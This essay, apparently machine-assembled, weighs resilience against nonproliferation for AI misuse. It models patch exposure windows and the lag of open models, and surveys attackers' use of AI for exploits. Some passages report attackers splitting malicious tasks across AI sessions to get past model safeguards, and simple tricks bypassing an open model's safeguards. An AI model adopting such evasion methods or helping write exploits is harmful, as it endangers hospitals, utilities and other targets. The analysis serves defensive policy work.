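# Slow adoption of defenses as a weakness of resilience strategies against AI misuse

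## The case for resilience and the objection from slow defenses

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a pathogen. Proposals for dealing with it are of two kinds. *Nonproliferation* limits who can obtain or use a dangerous capability, for example by having governments license the developers of powerful models, control exports of the chips that train them, or forbid certain releases. *Resilience* accepts that the capability will spread and tries to reduce the resulting harm by strengthening likely targets and improving recovery from attacks. Most people in the debate want some of both. They disagree about which to rely on more, in large part because they disagree about how long defenses take to reach the hospitals, water companies and school districts that need them.

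In software, a *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program or device that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. When the maker learns of a flaw, it usually releases a fix, called a *patch*, which every organization running the program must install. If an AI model became able to find vulnerabilities and write exploits without expert help, a nonproliferation policy would limit access to a few vetted users. Under a resilience policy, software makers would run such a model on their own code, fix the flaws it found, and try to get the patches onto customers' machines before attackers could exploit those flaws.

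The biological case is similar. If a model could walk a novice through making a dangerous virus, nonproliferation would mean withholding the model or training the knowledge out of it. Resilience would mean that companies selling made-to-order DNA check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens, health authorities watch for unusual outbreaks, and someone stockpiles masks in advance.

*Open-weight models* make restriction harder in both cases. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on private hardware and retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply.

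### Why restrictions wear out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner treats a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as the clearest statement of the view she opposes. They propose to track advanced chips, secure the weights of models that terrorists could misuse, and build in safeguards to keep the models from helping with attacks. Toner accepts that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that somebody would attempt them, and that society cannot now reliably prevent them. But she rejects the inference that the only remedy is to keep such models out of circulation indefinitely.

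Her reason is that although training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, the cost of matching a given level of performance falls fast once someone has reached it. Bernardi and colleagues give an early example. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a small number of enormous computing clusters, but to monitor a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more and smaller actors every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a tactical nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little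 uranium.

If she is right, restriction can only last for a limited time. That leaves open what happens afterwards, and Toner is impatient with opponents of nonproliferation who show that the policy is draconian and leaky and then stop, as though the danger had gone away too.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for resilience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, is transformative but takes effect slowly and remains under human control.

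Their claim about speed concerns *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through the people and organizations that could use it, which they distinguish from inventing methods and building products. They write of earlier general-purpose technologies, "Diffusion occurs over decades, not years." Their main example is the electric dynamo. Its benefits barely showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they had rearranged their buildings and working practices around it. They expect caution to slow diffusion further where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found mostly simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One more complex product, a tool from the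 health-software firm Epic for predicting sepsis, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in such high-stakes work.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that whether a model's output causes harm depends on context the model usually lacks. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into handing over a password, can look just like marketing, so a model that drafts persuasive emails has no sound basis for refusing one and writing the other. They would therefore put the main defenses "downstream", at the points an attack has to get through. Against phishing, these are mail filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training; against biological weapons, they are controls on buying materials and the screening of orders. Following Marchant and Stevens, two scholars of technology governance,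 they define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and they include work done before any harm occurs, such as building early-warning systems and giving software developers incentives to adopt defensive AI. They also include releasing models openly so that defenders everywhere have good tools, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

They reject nonproliferation almost entirely because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and as training gets cheaper, a government would need ever harsher measures to contain it. Relying on containment also makes a society brittle, since a single theft of weights or failure of a safeguard can defeat it. They expect AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers, because the owner of a system can search it for flaws and fix them first. This last point is a judgment about the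 *offense-defense balance*, which is whether a given capability or investment helps attackers or defenders more.

### The objection

Put the two halves of the essay side by side and a difficulty appears.

1. Resilience reduces harm only where somebody has actually installed the defenses.
2. Most defenses have to pass through organizations, such as hospitals, utilities, banks and health departments, that adopt new tools and practices slowly.
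3. An attacker, who may be one person with a laptop, can use a new capability without waiting for any of those organizations to change.
4. So there can be a period in which attackers have the capability and many of their targets do not yet have the defense, and harm can arrive first.

The conclusion is a modest one. Nothing in it says how long the period lasts or how much damage anyone does during it.

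Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases also don't establish that defenses in particular are slow. Installing a patch is a much smaller job than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, so the decades it took to electrify industry are a poor guide to how long a hospital takes to update a server. But their explanation of slow adoption applies to patches better than their timescales do. Hospitals are careful with new software because people get hurt when it fails, and a patch is new software. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that knocked out systems at airports in 2024. An administrator who remembers it has a decent reason to spend time testing a patch before installing it.

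The claim that attackers can avoid the adoption delays defenders face is stronger for software than for biology. Someone with a working exploit can use it the same day. An attacker who has only instructions for a pathogen still has to obtain materials, access specialized equipment and develop considerable hands-on skill, and defenders can intervene at each step.

A sharper version of the complaint is that Narayanan and Kapoor are inconsistent, because they rely on slow diffusion when they reassure people about their jobs and on fast diffusion when they reassure them about attacks.

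### Thompson's challenge and the 2026 answer

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, admires the original essay and accepts its economics. He notes that three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, American growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whom people had expected AI to displace. He also considers it normal for a new technology to bring contests between offense and defense, such as locks against lockpicks or viruses against antivirus software, that end in a new equilibrium without destroying the world.

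Thompson then asks what happens if the thesis is wrong. He describes the view that AI systems able to write their own code will improve themselves, and cites Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, who estimates a 60 percent chance that AI reaches this threshold by 2028. On this view, frightening capabilities could develop rapidly and strain the economy, the law and government at once. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." If this view is right, the history of locks and lockpicks is a poor guide, because the next attack may come in a field where nobody has started building a defense.

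Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight Institute. They quote Thompson as saying that an abnormal technology compels the government to stop companies selling products it considers too dangerous, and they fairly complain that he leaves the restrictions vague. They begin their own answer by distinguishing their argument about the labor market, which rests on the speed of diffusion, from their argument about misuse, which rests on the offense-defense balance and on society's ability to build up its defenses. They concede that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

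Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defense for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They think AI might do something similar, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended and at real risk. They propose public investment in AI-assisted red-teaming (authorized attempts to break into a system to find its weak points) for these organizations, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. They are encouraged by the precedent of automated bug-finding tools, which surpassed human researchers years ago and came to be used mainly by defenders.

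They blame weak state capacity for how little of this has happened. Resilience requires legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and fast distribution of information to many recipients. Decades of accumulated veto points and procedure have left the American federal government bad at all of these. They think restricting a few AI companies is the worse choice, even though it looks easier because the executive can do it alone. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck that AI lacks.

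This does refute the charge of inconsistency. Someone can believe both that hospitals will be slow to adopt AI and that AI bug-finding favors defenders, because which side gains more from a tool is a separate question from how soon either side adopts it.

It does not solve the practical problem. Imagine a software company that uses AI to find and fix a flaw within a week, and a clinic that installs the fix a year later. The technology has favored the defender at the company, but until the clinic installs the fix, it favors anyone who has found the same flaw there. The speed of diffusion therefore still matters to the misuse argument, because it helps determine the offense-defense balance for a particular organization. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not dispute this, since they say that the defensive work will not happen automatically. But weak state capacity explains the delay without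 shortening it, and their strategy relies heavily on the functions of government they describe as broken. A licensing regime for AI models would also need a competent state, though in fewer places.

### If diffusion is faster than claimed

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the premise that diffusion is slow. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may never have bought a good sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A 2024 study put AI use among legal professionals at 79 percent, up from 19 percent a year before, and in a survey of government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week. Little of this use needed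 a procurement decision, because chatbots are general enough that people simply start using them, often against their employer's policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that counting users, as these figures do, overstates adoption. They noted that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a staffer can get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

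Even if the AI Futures Project is right, defenses may not spread quickly, because the evidence is about individuals who go around their institutions, which attackers can do and defenders mostly cannot. A doctor can consult a chatbot without asking the medical director, but she cannot patch the hospital's imaging system or replace its firewall on her own. On this evidence, rapid informal adoption would arm attackers sooner, while the slowest part of the defense would remain about as slow as before because it needs institutions to act.

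The AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary defenses would work at all against far more capable systems. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides adversaries into the Mossad, which no defense can stop, and everyone else, against whom a good password is enough. The group is mainly concerned here with hostile superintelligence, and it allows that downstream controls might work indefinitely if AI stays limited. The two camps disagree about how long that will be. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, says that the *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year improvement. The objection from slow defenses does not depend on which forecast is right, because a cheap and competent tool for writing exploits would be enough to raise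 it.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Some defenses depend less than others on the slow organizations, and Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to sort them. They describe a chain in which someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it harmfully, and that use causes an initial harm that leads to wider damage. Measures that act on development or diffusion, such as nonproliferation, modify the capability. They call measures that act later adaptation, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. (Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt.) There are three kinds of adaptation.

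- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. In the case of cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure, their examples include international agreements to track and prosecute the attackers.
- *Defense* accepts that someone will attempt the attack and lowers its chance of success, for instance by using AI to detect and patch vulnerabilities or by sharing information about threats.
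- *Remedy* accepts that the attack has succeeded and limits what follows, with backup power for hospitals, compensation schemes, and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

The scheme shows how many parties have to act. A few dozen DNA suppliers that screen their orders protect everyone the pathogen would have harmed, even people who do nothing. A patch protects only the machines that have it, so thousands of organizations must each install it. Backup generators are slow and costly to install, but they help a hospital even in attacks that nobody foresaw. The objection from slow adoption is therefore strongest against measures that each potential victim must install separately.

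Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that society may not carry any of this out. Even when some groups understand a risk and know what to do about it, others may not, institutions may lack the money or technical staff, and countries may fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could create problems faster than institutions can put solutions in place, and that some of the damage could be irreversible.

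### Buying time

Instead of restricting dangerous capabilities indefinitely, Toner proposes using the time before they spread to prepare for them. Such a capability usually appears first in a few leading models that their developers keep private, and later becomes widely available in cheaper or openly released ones. She calls this gap an *adaptation buffer*. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can help infrastructure operators rework their security, build the newest capabilities into widely used defensive software, expand disease monitoring, and develop antivirals that work against many viruses. She presents these as sketches and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

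There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay the wide availability of a capability, and Toner favors limited, targeted delays of this kind. With better forecasting, people can also learn earlier what is coming. Resilience and nonproliferation therefore seem less opposed than they did at first. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. The remaining disagreement is with people who want lasting restrictions.

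But a delay does not protect anyone by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organizations access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity work, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software ahead of attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon support the idea but consider it badly incomplete. The first partners are at the leading edge of the software industry. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities are what they call trailing-edge organizations, with old systems, too few security staff and little prospect of outbidding banks for more. Access to a model does not give such an organization the people to run it or a safe way to fit it into daily operations. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the head start will be wasted unless someone decides which defenders need help first, turns the models into tools that work in a water plant, and sends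 engineers to install them.

Their warning example is China's "zero Covid" policy. After harsh early lockdowns, the country kept the virus out, and people traveled freely within its borders for about two years. But China did not use that time to prepare adequately for reopening. Its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones, and too few of the vulnerable elderly took them. As a result, a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

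Toner accepts that this could happen with AI. She writes that the buffer may turn out too short, or that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may prove extremely difficult, and that AI-aided attacks could then do huge damage. The objection to resilience alone therefore applies to temporary restriction too. Only a permanent restriction would avoid it, and Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor all give reasons to think no government could maintain one without unacceptable downsides. How much a buffer helps an organization depends on how fast the organization moves and how long the buffer lasts, which Narayanan and Kapoor put at a few months at most and Ee and Kraprayoon at about eight months. With eight months' notice, a hospital that needs six months to install the relevant defenses is ready in time, but one that needs two years is exposed for sixteen months.

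## How the exposure window is calculated

A machine's *exposure window* opens when attackers can use a flaw in it and closes when somebody installs the fix. But an attacker usually faces thousands of machines, whose owners install the fix on different days or not at all, so the useful number is the share of machines still exposed on the day of the attack.

### A model of patching

A simple formula gives that share:

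E(t) = n + (1 − n) × 2^(−t/h)

- *t* is the number of days since the maker released the patch.
- *E(t)* is the share of systems still exposed on day t.
- *n* is the share that nobody will ever patch, perhaps because the owner has forgotten the machine or the maker no longer supports it.
- *h* is the half-life of the rest, in days. After h days half of the patchable systems still lack the patch, after 2h days a quarter, and so on.

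The model is illustrative. It assumes that all organizations that patch at all do so at the same steady pace, though real organizations differ a great deal. The numbers below are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

If n is 30 percent and h is 14 days, then on day 1 the term 2^(−1/14) is about 0.95 and the exposed share is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95, or about 97 percent. By day 30 the term is 2^(−30/14), or about 0.23, and the exposed share is about 46 percent. The table adds a later date and two possible improvements.

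| | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 30%, h = 14 days | 97% | 46% | 31% |
| n = 30%, h = 7 days | 93% | 34% | 30% |
| n = 15%, h = 14 days | 96% | 34% | 16% |

Patching twice as fast is a large achievement for any organization, but it protects only about three more systems in a hundred against an attacker who strikes on day 1. It helps much more against an attack on day 30. By day 90 it makes little difference, because nearly everyone who was ever going to patch has already done so. On day 30, halving the share of systems that are never patched helps as much as patching twice as fast, and after that it helps far more.

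The half-life is also easy to misread as the time it takes for half of all systems to be patched. With these numbers, 65 percent of all systems are still exposed after 14 days, and it takes about 25 days for that share to fall to half. Someone who timed only installed patches would report a median of 14 days and leave out the 30 percent of systems that are never patched.

E(t) is the chance that a system picked at random is exposed, and attackers don't have to pick at random. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists among the attacker's advantages that he chooses whom to strike and needs only one success. If an office has ten computers and each has a 30 percent chance of being unpatched, the chance that at least one is open to attack is 97 percent. (That assumes the ten are independent. Computers in one office tend to get their updates together, so the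 true figure would be lower.)

The formula also measures exposure from when users can install the fix, which may be too late. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before they ship the update, and anyone can study that code to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the interval between publication and release the patch gap. They found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could write exploits for the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered. During the patch gap, the exposed share is 100 percent because users can't yet install the fix.

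### Adding a head start

An adaptation buffer can greatly reduce exposure to an immediate attack, whereas faster patching does little. Suppose defenders get a bug-finding model B days before attackers do, and need d days to find a flaw and write the patch. If an attacker strikes t days after the capability spreads, the patch will have been available for B − d + t days. With a buffer of 120 days, 30 days to produce the patch and an attack on the first day (t = 1), that is 91 days. In the worked example, this reduces the exposed share from 97 percent to 31 percent.

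This works only for flaws that defenders find during the buffer. If an attacker is the first to find a flaw after that, patching starts from day zero, as before. The buffer also has to be long compared with the half-life. For organizations with a half-life of six months instead of two weeks, the same head start leaves 79 percent of systems exposed, and a seven-month buffer leaves 65 percent.

Where the fix requires new equipment, a buffer of months is almost useless. If utilities replace pumping-station controllers every 25 years on a steady schedule, they replace 4 percent of them a year, so a six-month buffer is long enough to replace 2 percent and a one-year buffer 4 percent. The operators would do better to use the time for a *compensating control*, such as disconnecting the controllers from the internet, which they can do in weeks if they have the staff.

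### How long the buffer lasts

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a buffer can reasonably be said to end when an open model that matches the leading closed models comes out. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, since an open model passes if it scores higher in 5 percent of statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

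Even that may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on an online forum, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that faulty hosting of the open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. Epoch AI also cautions that leading laboratories sometimes keep their best models to themselves. Such a model lengthens the true lag, but it gives a hospital or a software company no head start unless the laboratory shares it.

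A general score may not reflect hacking ability, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, on which the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from tests in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

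AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the networks had no active defenders. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Other estimates fall in or near the same range. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a closed model about six months older. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put open models about 5.7 months behind on hacking. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that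 the lag might grow to nine months for Chinese models, as the United States tightened the rules on renting out advanced chips and American laboratories made it harder to train rival models on their outputs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does not show such an increase; on December 3 it put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general ability.

The buffer that Project Glasswing was meant to use may already have ended. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own, like Mythos Preview. They also report that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, however, places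 GLM-5.3 well behind the closed frontier. A lag of six to seven months would put the model at the frontier's level in early 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced.

These two findings are compatible. GLM-5.3 may be able to do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less well. A buffer ends when an open model is good enough for the attack in question, which can be some time before it equals the model that opened the buffer. In the meantime, according to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Finding a flaw comes before day zero in the patching model, so the protection this provided depends on how many of the fixes had reached users' machines by August.

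The lag between models can also differ from Toner's buffer, which begins when people can clearly forecast a capability. She thought this point had already come for helping novices make known pathogens when OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to do so. But she also points out that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer.

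### When both sides search harder

So far the flaw has been a given. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens earlier on, when attackers and defenders are both looking for flaws and both start to put more effort into it. They count *zero days*, the flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. In slightly simplified notation, the expected number is

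S = A × (V − D) / V

where V is the total number of flaws in the software, A is the number the attacker finds and D is the number the defender finds. The fraction (V − D)/V is the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw on the attacker's list.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the defender has probably missed nine of the attacker's ten, so the attacker has nine zero days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because an invader can go around it.

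Some of their assumptions matter little, such as the assumption that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If automated tools tend to find the same flaws for everyone, that favors defenders. Their assumption that no new flaws appear matters more because, as they say, defenders win in the long run only by finding most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones come in. The model also includes only one round of searching. They suspect that further rounds would not change the pattern but have not explored this in depth.

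The count understates the exposure of slow adopters because a flaw drops out of it as soon as the defender finds it. This is correct for zero days by definition, but an attacker can still use a known flaw against any system that lacks the patch. If 30 percent of systems lack any given patch, which is the floor in the worked example, the number of the attacker's flaws that work on an average system is A × (1 − 0.7 × D/V).

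| Flaws each side finds, of 100 | Zero days | Flaws usable on an average system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 |

The right-hand column peaks at about 36 and then hardly falls, even when defenders have found every vulnerability. If half or more of the systems lacked each patch, it would never fall, and more searching by both sides would always help attackers. This calculation is still optimistic for defenders because it ignores what attackers learn from reading the patches.

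The result also depends on whether defenders invest at all. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025), who coined the term "trailing-edge organizations", call it trivial that an attacker who invests will beat a defender who does not. In the formula, if the attacker goes from finding 10 flaws to finding 100 while the defender stays at 10, the attacker has 90 zero days. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that the world will spend $213 billion on security in 2025, but say that this spending is spread very unevenly. Google was able to use AI to find and fix a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the bug reached a release, while in a British government survey only 32 percent of businesses even had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

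Garfinkel and Dafoe partly answer this, because they treat everyone with an interest in patching as a single "defender." When Google finds a bug in SQLite, a clinic that uses SQLite benefits without having looked for bugs itself, so it matters little that clinics don't search popular software for bugs. The larger problems are that clinics are slow to install patches and that many, as Murphy and Stone observe of software users generally, also depend on homegrown programs and custom-built systems that no large company is searching for bugs. More bug-hunting at Google would not help with either problem.

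## How quickly attackers take up AI

The patching formula takes the day of the attack as given, but that day depends on how soon criminals and spies start using new AI tools. There are good reasons to expect them to start before hospitals do.

Criminals skip procurement and certification, and they can also tolerate failures that would drive away a company's customers. A criminal can run an unreliable tool against a thousand targets, fail on 990 of them and still have ten victims, while no hospital would install a defensive tool that fails 99 percent of the time. A few early adopters can do a lot of damage even if most criminals are slow to learn, because one competent gang can attack thousands of organizations, whereas a hospital that adopts a defense early protects only itself.

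Attackers don't need much money to use AI either. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts saw several groups break into organizations with open-source AI frameworks written for authorized security testing. In November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these frameworks, ARTEX, since at least August, against targets including health care, energy and government. Other criminals break into a company's cloud account, run AI models at its expense and resell the access. In the worst cases the victim's bill reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

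### What slows them down

Lack of skill still limits attackers. The frameworks can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities, but an attacker who can't tell a working exploit from a plausible fake will waste a lot of time. After official patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out in October 2026, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) describes reviewing published exploit code for the security company VulnCheck. He writes that AI has increased the volume, but that his team most often rejects postings because they contain no exploit code at all.

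The most capable models come with safeguards. The security company Rapid7 found that some attackers get around them by splitting a malicious task across several AI sessions, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). An attacker can avoid this extra work by running an open-weight model, but it will be some months behind the most capable ones.

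To make money from a break-in, a criminal still has to find something worth stealing or encrypting, negotiate with the victim and launder the money, and a better exploit helps with none of this. Of the 63 posts Rapid7 monitored on underground markets in the third quarter of 2026, 41 advertised ready-made access to a network and only 14 concerned exploits, mostly for flaws that were already public. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that gangs can often buy access to a network instead of breaking in themselves.

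Criminals have also become much faster without AI. Some groups specialize in breaking in and pass the access to others who steal data or hold it to ransom. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant, the Google incident-response firm where he works, attributes the drop to closer coordination, in which the first group now installs the second group's preferred software during the break-in.

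AI tools can increase an attacker's risk of arrest, though that risk matters less to someone whose government will not extradite him. Google's analysts say current AI frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make attackers easier to catch. One operator left his server open to the internet, so the analysts could read his files.

Old methods still work, which is probably the main reason attackers don't take up AI faster. Talos, the threat-research arm of the network-equipment maker Cisco, found that 32 percent of the vulnerabilities attackers targeted most in 2025 were at least ten years old, as Help Net Security reported in *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* (2026). Ransomware gangs relied heavily on valid user accounts. In Mandiant's investigations, phone calls that tricked staff were the second most common way in. An attacker who can get a password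 by calling the help desk has little reason to learn a new framework.

Attackers make little use of AI partly because defenders have left old vulnerabilities unfixed. If hospitals and utilities fixed them, more attackers would have a reason to take up AI, so the slow uptake is little reason for confidence in a resilience strategy.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, describes malware that queries a language model during an attack, and a password-stealing program that used the victim's own AI tools to look for login credentials. But Mandiant declines to call 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". It says most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

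In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its AI coding agent, to run full attack chains against roughly 30 targets around the world, according to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing*. The campaign was small, but it matters for adoption because the group used a commercial product that programmers use for ordinary work, and did not have to wait for anyone to build an attack tool.

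In November 2026, Google reported that its analysts had for the first time seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop" in the previous quarter. The evidence came from software on the open server, which compared popular web applications before and after a patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Ament, Edelman and Barry had shown that an open-weight model could do this kind of work with Firefox. The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and had labeled the project a pilot. The analysts also found signs that a Chinese group was building its own automated framework, probably for espionage.

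It is hard to say how typical these cases are. Rapid7 found that 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described AI playing an operational part, and in the documented cases humans still chose the targets and objectives. The share of attacks that use AI could be lower than 8 percent, because researchers are more likely to write up an attack that used it. It could also be higher, if investigators usually find the exploit and can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

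John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still pursue known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. His description fits most of this evidence. He concludes that defenders need AI agents too, which Google sells. Whether or not he is right about that, faster attacks on known flaws increase the risk to organizations that patch slowly, because patches would have stopped those attacks.

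### Measuring the time to exploit

*Time to exploit* is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patching to its first known use in an attack. Google and Mandiant have the best-known series, measured from the patch's release. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives averages of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the average at −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

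The average can be negative because flaws that attackers used before a patch was available count as negative numbers. Mandiant calls these flaws *zero-days*, and calls those first used after the patch *n-days*. (Garfinkel and Dafoe use "zero-day" slightly differently.) Suppose attackers used five flaws 30 days before the patch and another five 16 days after it. The average is −7 days, yet machine owners had 16 days to install the fix for five of the ten flaws. For the other five, even immediate patching would not have prevented the first attacks.

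The average time to exploit can fall because attackers exploit patched flaws sooner or because zero-days make up more of the sample, but only faster exploitation of patched flaws makes patching more urgent. Zero-days were already common in 2023. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, by matthewnichols (2024), a post on Google's security forum, counts 97 of them among the 138 flaws in that year's sample. For n-days alone, StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, cites Google's finding that attackers exploited 12 percent within a day of the patch, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. Even a fairly slow organization had time to patch the remaining 44 percent.

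The sample also contains only flaws that someone caught attackers using, a small minority of all flaws. According to TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*, organizations have become better at detecting zero-day attacks, many of which may have gone unnoticed in earlier years. Better detection would lower the average even if attackers had not changed. Most of the fall, from 63 days to five, had also happened by 2023, before AI models were much use for writing exploits, so AI was not the main cause.

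VulnCheck uses a different measure, the time from the publication of a flaw's entry in the public CVE list to the earliest evidence of an attack. It includes every flaw newly added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, however old. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws exploited on or before publication day also fell, from 29 percent to 23 percent, and the number exploited within a month held steady at roughly 200. An attack that precedes the CVE entry is not always a zero-day, because a public advisory sometimes comes before both, as VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

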